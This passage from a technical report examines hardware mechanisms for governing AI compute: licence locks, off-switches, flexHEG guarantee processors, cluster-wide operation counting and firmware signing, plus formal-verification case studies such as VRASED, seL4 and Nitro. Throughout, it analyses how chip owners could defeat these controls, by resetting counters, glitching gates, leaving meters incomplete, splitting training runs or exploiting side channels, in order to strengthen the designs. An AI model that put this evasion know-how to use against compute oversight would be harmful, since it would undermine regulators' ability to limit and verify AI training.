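This holds for any number of licences, operations and power cuts. Trying to prove the same thing about real firmware would also catch some serious bugs. Firmware would probably subtract from the budget in batches, since checking before every operation would be too slow. If it checks only that *b* is above zero and then subtracts 1,000 when 300 are left, the result wraps round to about 1.8 × 10^19 in a 64-bit register that can't hold negative numbers. If the meter counts clock cycles, the chip can then run for more than 300 years. The proof would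 fail at the subtraction, because *b* goes up.

The firmware also has to write *n*, read it back, and only then set *b*. If it loads the budget first and the write to *n* then fails, the owner can use up the budget and load the same licence again. *n* can be stored in antifuses, tiny links that the chip can close but never reopen. Writing to them takes a high voltage, and Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, warns that an attacker may be able to disable the voltage source.

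A chip that never runs satisfies its rule, *E* ≤ *I*, just as the boot stage that always halts satisfies its own. A buyer would also want a proof that a valid new licence always unlocks the chip, but this design doesn't have that property. If the regulator ever issues a licence with the largest number the counter can hold, no later licence can have a higher one, and the chip can never run again once its budget runs out.

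### Taking away the assumptions

If the owner can forge signatures, *E* ≤ *A* still holds, but *A* ≤ *I* fails because he can write his own licences. He might forge them by stealing the regulator's private key, so Petrie suggests requiring several regulators to sign each licence. Theft of the chip maker's firmware key is just as dangerous, because the regulator's public key is part of the firmware image and anyone who can sign firmware can replace it with his own.

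If the owner can reset *n*, the chip will accept an old licence again. With *r* resets, one licence for *B* operations allows (*r* + 1) × *B* of them, so there is no longer any limit. Ordinary flash memory is easy to rewrite. Signing the stored record doesn't help much, because the owner can copy it before he uses a licence and restore it afterwards with its signature intact. Petrie would use the same kind of one-way fuses that hold the minimum firmware version, but he expects only tens or hundreds of spare bits. If every licence uses one bit, 100 bits allow a licence every 18 days for five years. The regulator could make the bits last longer by issuing larger licences, but then a chip would run for longer after the regulator decided to stop it.

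A changeable device number does similar damage across a fleet, because one licence then unlocks thousands of chips.

Bypassing the gate breaks the other half of the proof, because *E* rises while *b* stays the same. The owner could glitch the chip at the moment of the check, or edit the circuit that halts it. He may not need tools if some part of the chip can do useful work without passing the check.

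An incomplete meter is harder to notice, because the theorem still holds for the operations the meter counts. The owner might cut a signal wire or find an arithmetic unit that the meter doesn't monitor. Petrie proposes comparing several meters and discarding the remaining budget if they disagree. Another problem is that a limit on cycles doesn't fix the number of operations. Petrie and Aarne put the H100's speed at about 2 × 10^15 eight-bit operations a second, so a licence for 10^15 cycles allows anything up to about 10^21 operations. Roughly 10,000 such licences would be enough for a training run at the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations.

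Engineers could prove that every path to the arithmetic units in the chip's design passes through both the gate and the meter, which is part of what the two mechanisms depend on.

### Thousands of locks on one chip

Petrie's embedded off-switches are mainly meant to stop attackers from bypassing the gate. He proposes scattering thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each controlling a minor but essential piece of logic, such as an adder or a switch that routes data. Without a licence, a block stops its piece of logic from working, which makes the chip's results useless. An attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the logic they control. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up about 0.5% of an H100.

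The blocks also don't need to store a counter. Each time the power comes on, a block starts with an allowance of zero and generates a random 128-bit number. The owner sends this number to the regulator, who signs a licence that works only for that number. An old licence works again only if its number recurs, and Petrie calculates that even after 36 trillion licences, the chance of a new number matching an old one is about 10^-25. In the proof, the condition that no number repeats replaces *k* > *n*.

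Here the random number comes from a chip in the owner's laboratory, rather than from the regulator's server as in the location protocol. The owner may be able to disturb the generator until it repeats a number. Petrie suggests combining several sources of randomness and giving some blocks a fuse counter instead of a random number generator.

Thousands of locks help against attacks that have to defeat them one at a time, but not against a design mistake, which every copy would share. This makes the block an unusually good candidate for formal verification, since engineers need to prove only one small circuit correct and the result applies to every copy. Petrie would also mix several designs on the same chip. Ansari points to a different weakness: the blocks lie exposed across the chip, with no single tamper-proof boundary around them.

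One of the alternative designs uses no cryptography, and its security estimate looks too high. Each block shares 10,000 secret bits with the regulator. A licence consists of 50 of those bits, and the block's random number determines which 50. After five years the licences could have revealed half of the secret, so Petrie estimates that an attacker must guess about 25 bits, which takes about a year at one guess a second. But 25 is an average, and if a wrong guess produces a new random number, some numbers will select mostly bits that the attacker already knows. The average chance of success per guess is then (3/4)^50, or about one in 1.8 million, and the attacker can expect to succeed in about three weeks. A formal specification would have to settle whether a wrong guess changes the number.

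Petrie designed the off-switch mainly to guard against a secret billion-dollar project outside government, and considers a state that openly attacks its own chips the harder case. The blocks must be built into new chips, which would take years to design and longer to replace older ones. Each round of licences would also send about 10 kilobytes of random-looking data out of the data centre, which may worry owners who keep their chips off the internet.

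### The flexHEG design

A licence lock limits how much a chip does but doesn't check what it computes. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) are meant to check that too. David Dalrymple came up with the concept, and the British research agency ARIA commissioned three reports on it, which appeared in April 2025. In the design Petrie and colleagues describe, a secure enclosure contains the AI chip and a second, smaller chip called the guarantee processor. This processor monitors the workload and signs claims about it, such as that training a model took fewer than a certain number of operations, without revealing anything else. Governments could also have it block workloads that break a rule.

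The guarantee processor's claims are only as reliable as the information it gets about the AI chip. In the most robust version, Petrie and Aarne place the processor at an interlock, a component that all data and instructions must pass through to enter or leave the chip. The AI chip can then be a black box, which makes verification much easier because a proof has to cover the guarantee processor and the interlock rather than a chip with 80 billion transistors and closed firmware.

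The interlock would encrypt the data it sends so that only approved chips could read it. According to Petrie and Aarne, encrypting all traffic on the fast links between H100s would take about 3% of each chip's computing power, and encrypting all traffic between a chip and its own memory would take about 11%. Ideally, dedicated circuits would do this work. For an outside developer, the most promising place for the interlock is the network card that connects a server to the rest of the cluster, because data centres can replace that card. From there the interlock can monitor traffic between servers. To monitor activity inside a server, it has to read the AI chip's memory through other components, and a skilled owner might be able to fake those readings.

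The enclosure protects all this from physical attack. A mesh of conductors in its wall could detect a breach and make a capacitor discharge into the chip, destroying it. The enclosure also has to let out as much as 1,200 watts of heat per chip, which makes it hard to seal. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat the best enclosures now available, but can't say what it would cost per device.

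A firmware-only version would be much quicker to introduce. Nvidia's GPUs reportedly contain 10 to 40 small processors, and firmware on one of these could do some of the guarantee processor's work. It would have direct access to the chip's state, and the signals it relied on would stay on the chip. But it would need Nvidia's cooperation and would have only the physical protection the chip already has. Outsiders would also find it harder to check than a separate open-source chip.

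### Counting operations across a cluster

A meter on one chip reveals little about a training run that uses 100,000 of them. Petrie and Aarne describe a way for interlocks to keep a joint count:

1. The operator switches each chip off for long enough to clear its memory.
2. The interlock creates a new session number for the chip and sets its count to zero.
3. Whenever the chip sends data to another chip, the interlock attaches its log, a list of every session it knows about and the operations each has performed.
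4. The receiving interlock adds any new sessions to its own log. Where it already has a session, it keeps the higher count.

Suppose chip P performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to Q, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If the chips exchanged only totals, Q would report 3,000, P would add its own 2,000, and the answer would be 5,000. With logs, Q returns "P: 2,000, Q: 1,000". P already has its own entry, so the total is correctly 3,000. If *L*ᵢ(*s*) is the count for session *s* in the log of chip *i*, then on a message from chip *j* the interlock computes

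$$L_i(s) \leftarrow \max\big(L_i(s),\, L_j(s)\big), \qquad T_i = \sum_s L_i(s)$$

where *T*ᵢ is the total for the data on chip *i*. Distributed systems have used the same rule since the 1980s, under the name of vector clocks, to track which events could have influenced which others. The property to prove is that no operation that influenced the data on a chip is missing from that chip's total. Induction works here too, with one step for each message.

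Long messages would complicate that proof. A chip may keep computing while it sends a message, so the end of the message can depend on operations missing from the log at the beginning. To address this, Petrie and Aarne have the sender declare a margin in advance, and the interlock stops the message if the count exceeds that margin.

The log stays manageable, at about 30 megabytes for a million sources, but Petrie and Aarne estimate that a complete record of what every chip did would grow by a gigabyte every second for 100,000 chips.

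The largest loophole is data from outside the system. An owner could save a half-trained model, restart the cluster with every count at zero, and load the model back in as "training data". To prevent this, the interlock records a hash of all incoming data. If there is more than a small amount, an auditor must confirm that it is genuine, or it has to wait before it can be used. Petrie and Aarne calculate that, with a limit of 10^26 operations per run and a wait of three months, reaching 10^27 would take ten restarts and at least 30 months.

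### Why nobody can specify "one large training run"

"Operations executed" has an exact meaning because every operation is an event in a circuit that either happened or didn't. Whether two operations belong to the same training run, however, depends on what the developer does with the results.

The counting protocol avoids this problem by using causal influence, counting every operation that could have affected the final data. This definition is exact, but it isn't quite what a regulator means by a training run. The protocol can undercount because it leaves out failed attempts whose results never reached another chip, even if the developer needed them to find the attempt that worked. It can also overcount, because if two unrelated projects pass messages through the same server, each project's log may include the other's operations. In a busy data centre, every log could approach the total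 for the whole building.

Even a perfect causal count can miss a training run that a developer deliberately splits up. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a mixture of experts, a model made of several networks that each handle some of the inputs. A developer could train ten networks separately, each with 9 × 10^25 operations, and combine them later. Each run would be legal under a limit of 10^26, although the finished system would have taken 9 × 10^26. During training, nothing about the chips distinguishes this from ten unrelated projects, because the difference lies in what the developer does afterwards. Petrie and colleagues suggest that regulators require reports on training runs and look for many similar runs happening at the same time.

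Rules about purpose are harder still. A model that searches software for vulnerabilities performs the same computation whether its user wants to fix or exploit them.

### Who signs the next version

The proof is of little use to rival states if one of them can replace the firmware. Petrie and Aarne propose that the chip should accept an update only if at least *k* of *n* parties have signed it. Their pseudocode checks each signature, ignores repeat signers, and accepts the firmware when the number of valid signatures reaches *k*. The pseudocode is short, so it should be easy to prove correct. But it identifies signers by name, so the proof would have to assume that no two names share a key.

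The size of *k* is a political question. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) analyses an arrangement in which every major state or bloc has to sign an update, so each has a veto. Without vetoes, a coalition could pass a rule that slowed only the type of chip a rival used. To block an update that needs *k* of *n* votes, a state must hold at least *n* − *k* + 1 of the *n* votes, and large states would probably insist on that many.

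Owners also have to install the updates. Aarne and Petrie would give every version an expiry date, perhaps three months away, after which the chip locks. But if each state has a veto, one that had secretly broken the locks on its own chips could refuse to sign the next version and disable everybody else's chips. They therefore let a majority extend the life of the current version, which creates another way to cheat. All the states could agree on a stricter version, and then a few of them could secretly sign an extension of the old one for use in a hidden data centre. The chips there would have no way to detect that a newer version exists. One remedy is to keep each state's signing key inside a device that numbers everything it signs and will not sign two conflicting versions. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research.

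Machine-checked proofs are especially attractive here because each state can rerun the proof on its own computers before it signs, without having to trust the state that wrote it. But complete proofs are expensive, and every update that changes the code needs a revised proof.

The case for a proof is strongest for code that nobody can update. Petrie and colleagues discuss a baseline ruleset, which would still permit a minimum of computation if a chip's licence or firmware expired. It would protect owners from a regulator who wanted to shut their chips down altogether. But nobody could force owners to install a corrected baseline, so any flaw in it would be as permanent as one in a boot ROM.

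### Whether the chip matches the design

A state may accept the proof and still suspect that its rival's factory built something else. Aarne and Petrie would have inspectors test about one finished device in every 1,000 and compare detailed images of it with the agreed design. If a proportion *p* of devices goes through inspection and *c* of them are compromised, the chance of picking at least one is

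$$1 - (1-p)^c$$

For *p* = 1/1,000 and 1,000 compromised devices, this is 63%. Imaging is expensive, so they suggest that it might cover only some of the sample. If inspectors image one sampled chip in ten, the chance that they image a compromised one falls to under 10%, and it reaches 63% again only if about 10,000 devices are compromised. These figures also assume that the images always reveal the change. Sampling therefore works best against fraud on the scale needed for a large training run. It offers little protection for an AI model's secrets, since a thief may need only one compromised chip.

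If states can't agree on a factory to make the guarantee processor, each bloc could make its own to the same specification. Every device would contain both processors and lock if their outputs differed. A backdoor in one processor would be useless without a matching one in the other. The specification would have to be exact, because if two honest teams interpreted an ambiguous sentence differently, their chips would shut themselves down. Either bloc could also disable the other's chips by deliberately making its own processor produce a different output.

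Aarne and Petrie think firmware and the processor's logical design are well suited to verification after the fact. They think physical defences, which rest on a less established science than cryptography, are much less suited to it, and they would rather have rival states design the enclosure together from the beginning.

States also need evidence that the agreed firmware is still on the chip months later. Attestation can report the current version, but an owner can claim that a chip was lost in transit and never let it report again. Aarne and Petrie suggest a register of chips with random inspections, tamper-resistant cameras, and logs that show when each device was off, so that its owner has to explain the gaps. A regulator could also renew licences only for chips that had recently attested, so a chip that stopped reporting would soon stop working if its lock was intact. If the owner had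 removed the lock, the chip would run without a licence, and the regulator would have to rely on inspectors or intelligence agencies to find it.

### What the designers have not solved

Dalrymple's original concept was a tamper-proof device with no software bugs. It would enforce the agreed rules by itself, so no authority would need to know who owned it or where it was. Petrie and colleagues, including Dalrymple, concluded that this was probably infeasible, at least for early versions. One obstacle was the promise that future updates would never add surveillance. To keep it, designers would need formal definitions of terms such as "backdoor" and "phoning home", and a layer of firmware that enforced them. Nobody could ever change that layer, so it would have to be right the first time.

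For a more modest system with a tamper-evident enclosure, Petrie and Aarne divide the remaining work into four projects. They suggest a budget of $10 million to $100 million.

| Project | Estimated effort | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Tamper-evident enclosure | 2 to 10 person-years | Whether seals and cameras can withstand expert attack and still allow repairs |
| Guarantee processor | 12 to 44 person-years | Whether existing network cards are secure enough, and how to make a design that distrustful parties can audit |
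| Accurate record of the workload | About 24 person-years | Whether an owner can feed the processor false data and keep the whole record consistent |
| Automatic rule checks | 14 person-years or more | How to combine records from many chips, and how to recognise, for example, reinforcement learning |

None of these estimates includes a separate allowance for formal proofs. The four projects also leave out several smaller problems. For instance, a regulator can easily prove that it issued a licence by showing it, but has no simple way to prove to a rival that it never issued one. Petrie and Aarne say they are most uncertain about how easily the mechanism would fit into modern AI hardware at short notice. They think deployment could take two to four years if it fits easily, but would otherwise have to wait until the chip designers built the mechanism in themselves.

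## VRASED: an attestation design proved secure and later found flawed

Location checks, meters and licence locks all depend on attestation, because a signed reply is of little use unless the checker knows what firmware produced it. In *Formally Verified Hardware/Software Co-Design for Remote Attestation*, De Oliveira Nunes, Eldefrawy and colleagues (2018) proved the combined hardware and software of their attestation design, VRASED, correct. They presented it at USENIX Security in 2019 and believed it was the first of its kind. In 2022 other researchers published attacks that broke properties the proof was supposed to guarantee.

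### What VRASED does

VRASED is for microcontrollers, the very small computers inside utility meters and car parts. Its designers built it on the MSP430, a 16-bit processor with a few kilobytes of working memory. The H100 reports which firmware it loaded at boot, whereas VRASED measures what is in memory when the request arrives, so it can catch malware that got in later. It works like this:

1. The verifier sends the device a fresh random challenge.
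2. Attestation code on the device derives a one-time key from the challenge and a permanent secret key, *K*.
3. With the one-time key, the code computes an HMAC of a chosen region of memory. An HMAC is a fingerprint that nobody can compute without the key.
4. The verifier, who also has *K*, works out what the HMAC should be and compares.

Since the verifier has *K*, it could forge the device's reports. That doesn't matter to a company checking its own sensors, but rival states would need signatures instead of a shared key.

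The designers assume an attacker who controls all the other software on the device. The attacker also controls the device's DMA (direct memory access) controllers, which read and write memory without going through the processor. The designers exclude physical attacks, so the attacker can't inject faults or rewrite the read-only memory (ROM).

### A hardware monitor and a verified HMAC

Doing all of this in hardware would cost too much on such a cheap chip, and software alone can't hide a key from malware. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues therefore split the work between the two. The attestation code is stored in ROM along with *K* and takes up about 4.5 kilobytes, nearly all of it an HMAC routine from HACL*, a cryptographic library that other researchers had already verified. A small hardware monitor checks seven signals from the processor. One is the program counter, which holds the address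 of the current instruction. Another indicates interrupts, which make the processor pause its current code and run other code. The other five describe memory accesses. If the monitor detects a forbidden combination, it resets the chip before the next instruction.

The designers wrote ten rules for the monitor in linear temporal logic, which adds time to ordinary logic. In this notation, **G** means "at every step", **F** means "at some later step", and *p* **U** *q* means that *p* holds until *q* does. The rule that protects the key is

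$$\mathbf{G}\,\{\, PC \notin CR \;\land\; \text{Read} \;\land\; \text{Addr} \in KR \;\rightarrow\; \text{reset} \,\}$$

where *PC* is the program counter, *CR* is the region that holds the attestation code, and *KR* is the region that holds the key. If any other code tries to read the key, the chip resets. Another rule stops DMA from reading it.

Several rules protect the code while it runs. It must start at its first instruction and finish at its last, because an attacker who could jump into the middle might misuse fragments of it. Any interrupt or DMA activity during the run causes a reset. The code also has a reserved area of working memory that no other software can access, and it can write only there and to the address for the result.

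A model checker verified all ten rules in 0.28 seconds on a desktop computer. It was this fast because the model contains only the monitor, not the processor that produces the seven signals. The proof relies on five axioms about the processor, including that the program counter is always accurate and that a reset clears every register (a small store for values the processor is using). Two more axioms cover the compiler, because no verified compiler existed for chips this small.

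### Joining the two proofs

HACL*'s proof guarantees the correct HMAC only under certain conditions. Nothing may reset or interrupt the code, and its instructions, the key and the attested memory must all stay the same while it runs. Malware would try to break each condition, and the monitor is there to stop it. The combined claim, which the designers call soundness, therefore needs only the absence of a reset:

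$$\mathbf{G}\,\{\, PC = \text{first} \land AR = M \land MR = c \land (\neg\text{reset}\ \mathbf{U}\ PC = \text{last}) \;\rightarrow\; \mathbf{F}\,[\,PC = \text{last} \land MR = \text{HMAC}(k_c, M)\,]\,\}$$

Here *AR* is the attested region, *M* is what it contains when the code starts, *c* is the challenge, *k*<sub>c</sub> is the one-time key, and *MR* is the address that holds first the challenge and then the result. The instructions and the key can't change because they are in ROM. The attested memory can't change because no other software runs, DMA is off, and the attestation code writes only to its own areas. (That last step works only if the attested region doesn't overlap those areas.)

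The designers also proved a security claim, stated as a game. The attacker can run the attestation code as often as he likes. He then receives a random challenge and wins if he can produce a valid HMAC for memory contents that the device didn't have. Anyone who could win with more than a negligible chance could also forge HMACs, which cryptographers believe is infeasible. The claim covers only memory at the time of measurement, so malware that deletes itself beforehand and returns afterwards doesn't violate it.

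Any proof assembled from separately verified parts has a similar structure. If *A* is the axioms, *H* the monitor's rules, *E* the conditions the code needs and *S* the correct result, then the two component proofs are

$$A \Rightarrow H \qquad\text{and}\qquad E \Rightarrow S$$

Getting from *A* to *S* also requires a proof that *H* and the axioms together imply *E*. Two correct component proofs are not enough if the monitor's rules fall slightly short of what the code needs, or if the two teams mean different things by *S*. HACL*'s result is stated in F*, a programming language for verified software, and VRASED's designers converted it into temporal logic by hand. The monitor itself needed no hand translation, because a tool translated its complete hardware source code for the model checker.

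VRASED's designers did catch one mismatch. HACL* doesn't guarantee that its routine erases its working memory, so traces of the key could remain there for malware to read. The monitor therefore keeps other software out of the reserved area.

For traces left in registers, VRASED relied on an axiom that the compiler leaves every register clean when a function returns. This looks too strong, because under ordinary compiler conventions a function restores some registers and can leave anything in the others.

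Timing has a similar gap. HACL*'s source code never branches on a secret, which limits what an attacker can learn from its running time. But the axiom about the compiler covers only correct results, so a compiler could add such a branch without violating it. *Wait a Cycle* (Van Dijck, Bognar and Van Bulck) later criticised security analyses of small devices for dismissing timing leaks, and showed that these leaks can undermine the devices' cryptography.

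Even so, trying to prove attestation secure exposed a bug in an earlier design called SMART. Interrupts stop a short time after software disables them, and an attacker could have accessed the key during that delay. SMART's designers had assumed that interrupts stop immediately.

### The flaws in VRASED and Sancus

*Mind the Gap* (Bognar, Van Bulck and Piessens, 2022) examines VRASED and Sancus, another security design for the MSP430. Sancus runs sensitive code in enclaves, protected regions of memory that other software can't read or change. In 2020 its designers made enclaves interruptible and proved by hand that interrupts gave an attacker no new way to learn an enclave's secrets. Van Bulck and Piessens were among those designers, so part of the 2022 paper attacks their own proof.

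Bognar and colleagues found numerous attacks, each of which broke a property that had been proved. They ran the attacks in simulations that reproduce the published designs clock cycle by clock cycle, so none needed laboratory equipment. Some exploited simple programming errors. They trace the flaws to three root causes.

One is a mismatch between the implementation and the model. Of the five layers of the trusted computing base, most such flaws belong to the hardware model, and the broken assumption is that the processor behaves as the model describes. Two years later, *Bridging the Gap* (Busi, Focardi and Luccio, 2024) reported an example in a newer version of Sancus. In the formal model, every attacker can observe when an enclave resets the machine. On the real hardware, only an attacker who can use interrupts can work out when the reset happened, and from that which way the enclave's code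 branched. Interrupts therefore give an attacker new information, which the proof had ruled out.

The attacker can also have an ability that the proof left out, even if the model matches the hardware perfectly. The most sophisticated attack in *Mind the Gap* uses a new side channel through DMA, extracting a secret from a by-product of the computation. VRASED's designers did consider DMA, but mostly as a way to read or write memory. Restricting which addresses DMA may access doesn't limit what an attacker can infer from how DMA behaves.

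The remaining cause is an error in the deduction itself, which can occur in the links between separate proofs. The final claim then doesn't follow, even if the component results are true and the chip satisfies every axiom. A model checker is unlikely to make this mistake, which is more likely to come from people choosing the rules, translating results from one language to another, or arguing that the component results together prove the final claim. This flaw is awkward for a regulator because checking the proof's assumptions on the real chip would not reveal it.

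None of the three is quite a wrong specification of what attestation should achieve. Leaving out an attacker's ability comes close, because the security claim has to define the attacker.

### Repairs and later attacks

Bognar and colleagues wrote patches for the implementation flaws and published them in their own copies of each project. They call the patches ad hoc and warn that these don't address the root causes or rule out further vulnerabilities. VRASED's designers don't seem to have published a formal reply.

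The flaws matter beyond VRASED because other designs build on it. *A Verified Architecture for Proofs of Execution on Remote Devices* (2019) describes one of these, APEX, which lets a device prove that it ran a particular piece of code and that the code produced a particular output. APEX's security argument relies on VRASED's, and Bognar and colleagues warn that their attacks may also work on APEX and two other derived designs. *CASU* (2022), a scheme for secure software updates, uses VRASED to authenticate each update and claims that this check "inherits the security properties of VRASED". The check could also inherit any flaws that remain in VRASED.

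Sancus's developers made fixes, and Busi, Focardi and Luccio then built a tool called ALVIE to look for remaining flaws. ALVIE starts with the working system instead of a hand-written model. It tries many sequences of attacker and enclave actions, builds a finite model from the responses, and checks whether an attacker can tell two secrets apart. If so, ALVIE generates the attack as a program that runs on the real system. It rediscovered all but one of the known mismatches and found two new ones in the latest version, including the problem with resets. If ALVIE finds nothing, the developer gets a statistical guarantee that covers only the actions he specified.

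In related work, *Exceptions Prove the Rule* by Busi, Degano and colleagues investigated side channels that remained in Sancus's interrupt handling and proposed a small fix to both the formal model and the implementation.

### Cerisier and arbitrary hostile code

A correct VRASED report identifies the code in memory, but the verifier still has to know whether that code does its job. *Cerisier* (Rousseau, Carnier and colleagues, April 2026) proves results that cover the attested code, the program that relies on it and any hostile program in between.

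In their simplest example, a client wants an enclave to run a calculation whose answer is 42. The client can reach the enclave only through an untrusted program, which might set up a different enclave, alter the message or never reply. The theorem is that if the client accepts an answer, the answer is 42, whatever the untrusted program does.

It may seem odd that a proof can cover code nobody has seen. It can because the processor is a capability machine, on which a program can use memory only through capabilities. A capability is a token that grants access to a certain range of addresses. Programs can pass these tokens on or restrict them but can't forge them, so no program can exceed the access it was given. Rousseau and colleagues express this as a "universal contract", a theorem about every program the machine could run. The proof of the example has three parts:

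1. The enclave attests only to 42. Its code is known, because the client checks its hash, so this is an ordinary proof about a program.
2. By the universal contract, no untrusted program can produce anything else that passes as a message from that enclave.
3. The client rejects any message that fails the check, so any answer it accepts is 42.

Rousseau and colleagues wrote all three in one logic and checked them in the Rocq proof assistant. Unlike VRASED's designers, they did not have to translate a result by hand, so errors in joining the parts are much less likely.

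Cerisier does less about the other two causes. It uses a mathematical model of a machine, loosely based on the CHERI-RISC-V processor design, and a real chip could differ from it. The universal contract covers every program, but the modeled machine has only registers and memory, with no clock, so the model excludes attackers who learn something by timing the enclave. The attestation is also local, between programs on the same machine, so a report to a distant regulator would also need a signature and a protocol.

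Cerisier also assumes that the hardware and firmware are correct. That is reasonable for someone writing an enclave, but in chip governance the regulator is worried about the firmware itself.

### Joining the parts of a location check or a meter

VRASED needs 450 milliseconds to measure four kilobytes on an 8 MHz processor. An AI chip is far faster, but a reply to a landmark in Hanoi has to arrive within about 0.9 milliseconds, so the chip would probably measure its firmware beforehand and leave only the signing for when the challenge came. The regulator would then know that the key belongs to a chip that started with approved firmware, and that something holding the key answered in time. The regulator would also need a proof that only the approved firmware, still working as intended, could have used the key since boot. Without that proof, the owner could have exploited a bug after boot to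 make the chip's location appear valid when it was false.

VRASED protects its key by stopping everything else while the attestation code runs. An AI chip uses DMA constantly to move data, so copying this approach would mean pausing the workload for every challenge. The alternative is to give the key a separate processor and memory that DMA can't reach. The proof would then have to cover the boundary between that processor and the rest of the chip, including what an attacker could learn from timing.

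Resets are a bigger problem for an operation count. VRASED's monitor can safely reset the device whenever it detects a violation, since malware could already trigger resets at any time. But a reset could erase the count. Suppose the hardware team proves that the count never falls except during a reset, and the firmware team assumes that it never falls. Both proofs may be correct, yet the owner can erase a month of recorded use by provoking a violation. In the licence lock described earlier, a reset that wipes the remaining budget only hurts the owner. The combined proof for an operation count has to cover the count's whole path, from the arithmetic units through storage that survives a reset to the signed report.

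VRASED's monitor adds only a few hundred lines to the hardware code, yet its designers missed flaws that Bognar and colleagues later found. These outsiders could examine the design because both teams had published their work. Outsiders can't examine most of Nvidia's firmware this way. ALVIE's method doesn't need source code, so a regulator could in principle use something like it on a finished chip and repeat the test after every update. A GPU is far too complicated to learn as a whole, but a location routine that takes a number and returns a signature might be small enough.

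## seL4 and Amazon's Nitro Isolation Engine: complete proofs of small systems and their cost

VRASED's proof covered a small monitor and one cryptographic routine, and its designers joined the two halves partly by hand. Two larger projects, seL4 and Amazon's Nitro Isolation Engine, have gone much further. seL4 is an operating-system kernel that a team in Sydney finished proving correct in 2009. The Nitro Isolation Engine keeps cloud customers apart on some of Amazon's servers. These projects are the best evidence that people can prove a whole working piece of systems software correct, and seL4's developers also recorded what their proof cost.

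### seL4, from specification to machine code

A kernel is the part of an operating system that has full control of the processor, so a single bug in it can do any amount of damage. A microkernel keeps that part as small as possible and moves everything else, including device drivers, into ordinary programs. seL4 is a microkernel with roughly 10,000 lines of code. Programs running on it can use memory only through capabilities, which are the same kind of unforgeable token as in Cerisier's machine, except that in seL4 the kernel enforces the rules.

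Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, describe the same kernel at four levels of detail:

1. The abstract specification states what each call to the kernel does, without saying how.
2. The design adds data structures and algorithms. A tool translated it from a prototype in the programming language Haskell.
3. The C code is a faster version that programmers wrote by hand from the prototype.
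4. The binary is the machine code that the compiler produced.

Each level refines the one above it, which means that it does nothing the level above doesn't allow:

$$\text{Beh}(\text{binary}) \subseteq \text{Beh}(\text{C}) \subseteq \text{Beh}(\text{design}) \subseteq \text{Beh}(\text{specification})$$

Here Beh is the set of all possible behaviours. Any property true of every behaviour in the specification is also true of every behaviour of the machine code.

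Engineers prove one of these links by defining when a state at one level matches a state at the next, then showing that every step preserves the match. As with the licence lock, the proof needs invariants, and finding and proving them took 80% of the effort on the link between specification and design. One invariant is that the kernel has no dangling pointers (references to objects that no longer exist). *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) reproduces a typical theorem about this invariant, which states that if the kernel has no dangling pointers, it still has none after swapping the contents of two valid capability slots.

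The team proved the upper links in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant. The link from C to binary also needs automatic solvers and a second proof assistant, so the whole chain isn't a single theorem in one system. But this link starts from the same formal account of C as the others, and it removes the need to trust the compiler.

A kernel that meets its specification can still be insecure, because the specification might permit something harmful. The team therefore proved that the specification enforces integrity (a program can't change data without permission) and confidentiality (it can't learn data without permission). The integrity proof took only 7.4 person-months, because the team proved the property about the specification and the correctness proof extends it to the code. Klein and colleagues estimate that proving integrity directly about the code would have taken about ten times as long.

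Confidentiality is harder to carry over from the specification to the code. Suppose the specification lets a call return either of two error codes. A kernel that chose between them according to another program's secret key would satisfy the specification but leak the key one bit at a time. Before proving confidentiality, the team had to remove such choices from the specification, which took 18.5 person-months, almost as much work as the proof itself. A specification for signing location replies could have the same weakness if it left any part of the reply unspecified.

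### What the seL4 proofs leave out

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the assumptions behind the proofs. Several would be hard to accept on an AI chip whose owner is the attacker.

| What seL4 assumes | Why it matters for a governance mechanism |
|---|---|
| About 340 lines of assembly code (on Arm chips) are correct | Chip firmware also needs assembly to control its hardware |
| About 1,200 lines of boot code leave the kernel in a correct initial state | Signature and rollback checks happen during boot |
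| The kernel manages caches and address translation correctly | An error here could expose the device key |
| Devices with direct memory access are absent or behave correctly | AI chips move data this way constantly |
| The hardware works as modelled and nobody has tampered with it | The owner can tamper with it |
| The model includes every channel through which secrets can leak | Signing time may reveal something about the key |

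The developers know that the last assumption is false, because their model contains no clock. The confidentiality theorem is still valid, but it covers only the channels in the model. The developers also acknowledge that they could have made mistakes in their treatment of virtual memory, where the proof assistant can't check that they found every condition the proof needs.

seL4's track record is still very good. According to the seL4 project, nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code since 2009. In the same period, its developers found small defects in every class of unverified code: the boot code, the compiler assumptions and the hardware assumptions. The boot code belongs to the code layer of the trusted computing base, but the proof didn't cover it. The other defects belong to the compiler and hardware model. This is the project's own account, but anyone can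 download the proofs and look for a counterexample.

Verification also found bugs before release. The team's fast route through the kernel for short messages originally took 224 processor cycles. Proving it correct uncovered a few defects in rare cases, and the checks added to fix them raised the figure to 259 cycles. Later work reduced it to 227.

### Amazon's Nitro Isolation Engine

A hypervisor lets several customers' virtual machines share one computer. Amazon placed the Nitro Isolation Engine underneath its existing hypervisor, where it controls which physical memory each virtual machine can use. According to Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, the rest of the hypervisor can't reach customers' data except through the engine's small set of calls. Amazon therefore doesn't have to verify the rest of the hypervisor to show that customers are isolated from one another.

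Mulligan (2025), in *Nitro Isolation Engine*, says that Amazon designed the engine for verification from the start. Amazon's engineers wrote it in a restricted subset of Rust and verified it in Isabelle/HOL. The models and proofs came to about 260,000 lines in December 2025, and Chong, Dockins and colleagues reported 330,000 in a 2026 conference talk.

Amazon has proved that the covered operations match their specification, always finish and never cause a run-time error. It has also proved integrity and confidentiality. The confidentiality theorem has to make an exception for information that a virtual machine is permitted to release, so the security claim depends partly on whether Amazon defined those exceptions correctly.

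The proof isn't complete yet. Mulligan's announcement claimed functional correctness "for all operations", and Chong and colleagues repeat the phrase but then give a narrower list. The proof covers the main calls for managing virtual machines, power management, various utilities and some of the handling of failed memory accesses. It does not yet cover managing attached devices or virtual interrupts. A regulator who read only the first claim would probably overestimate what the proof covers.

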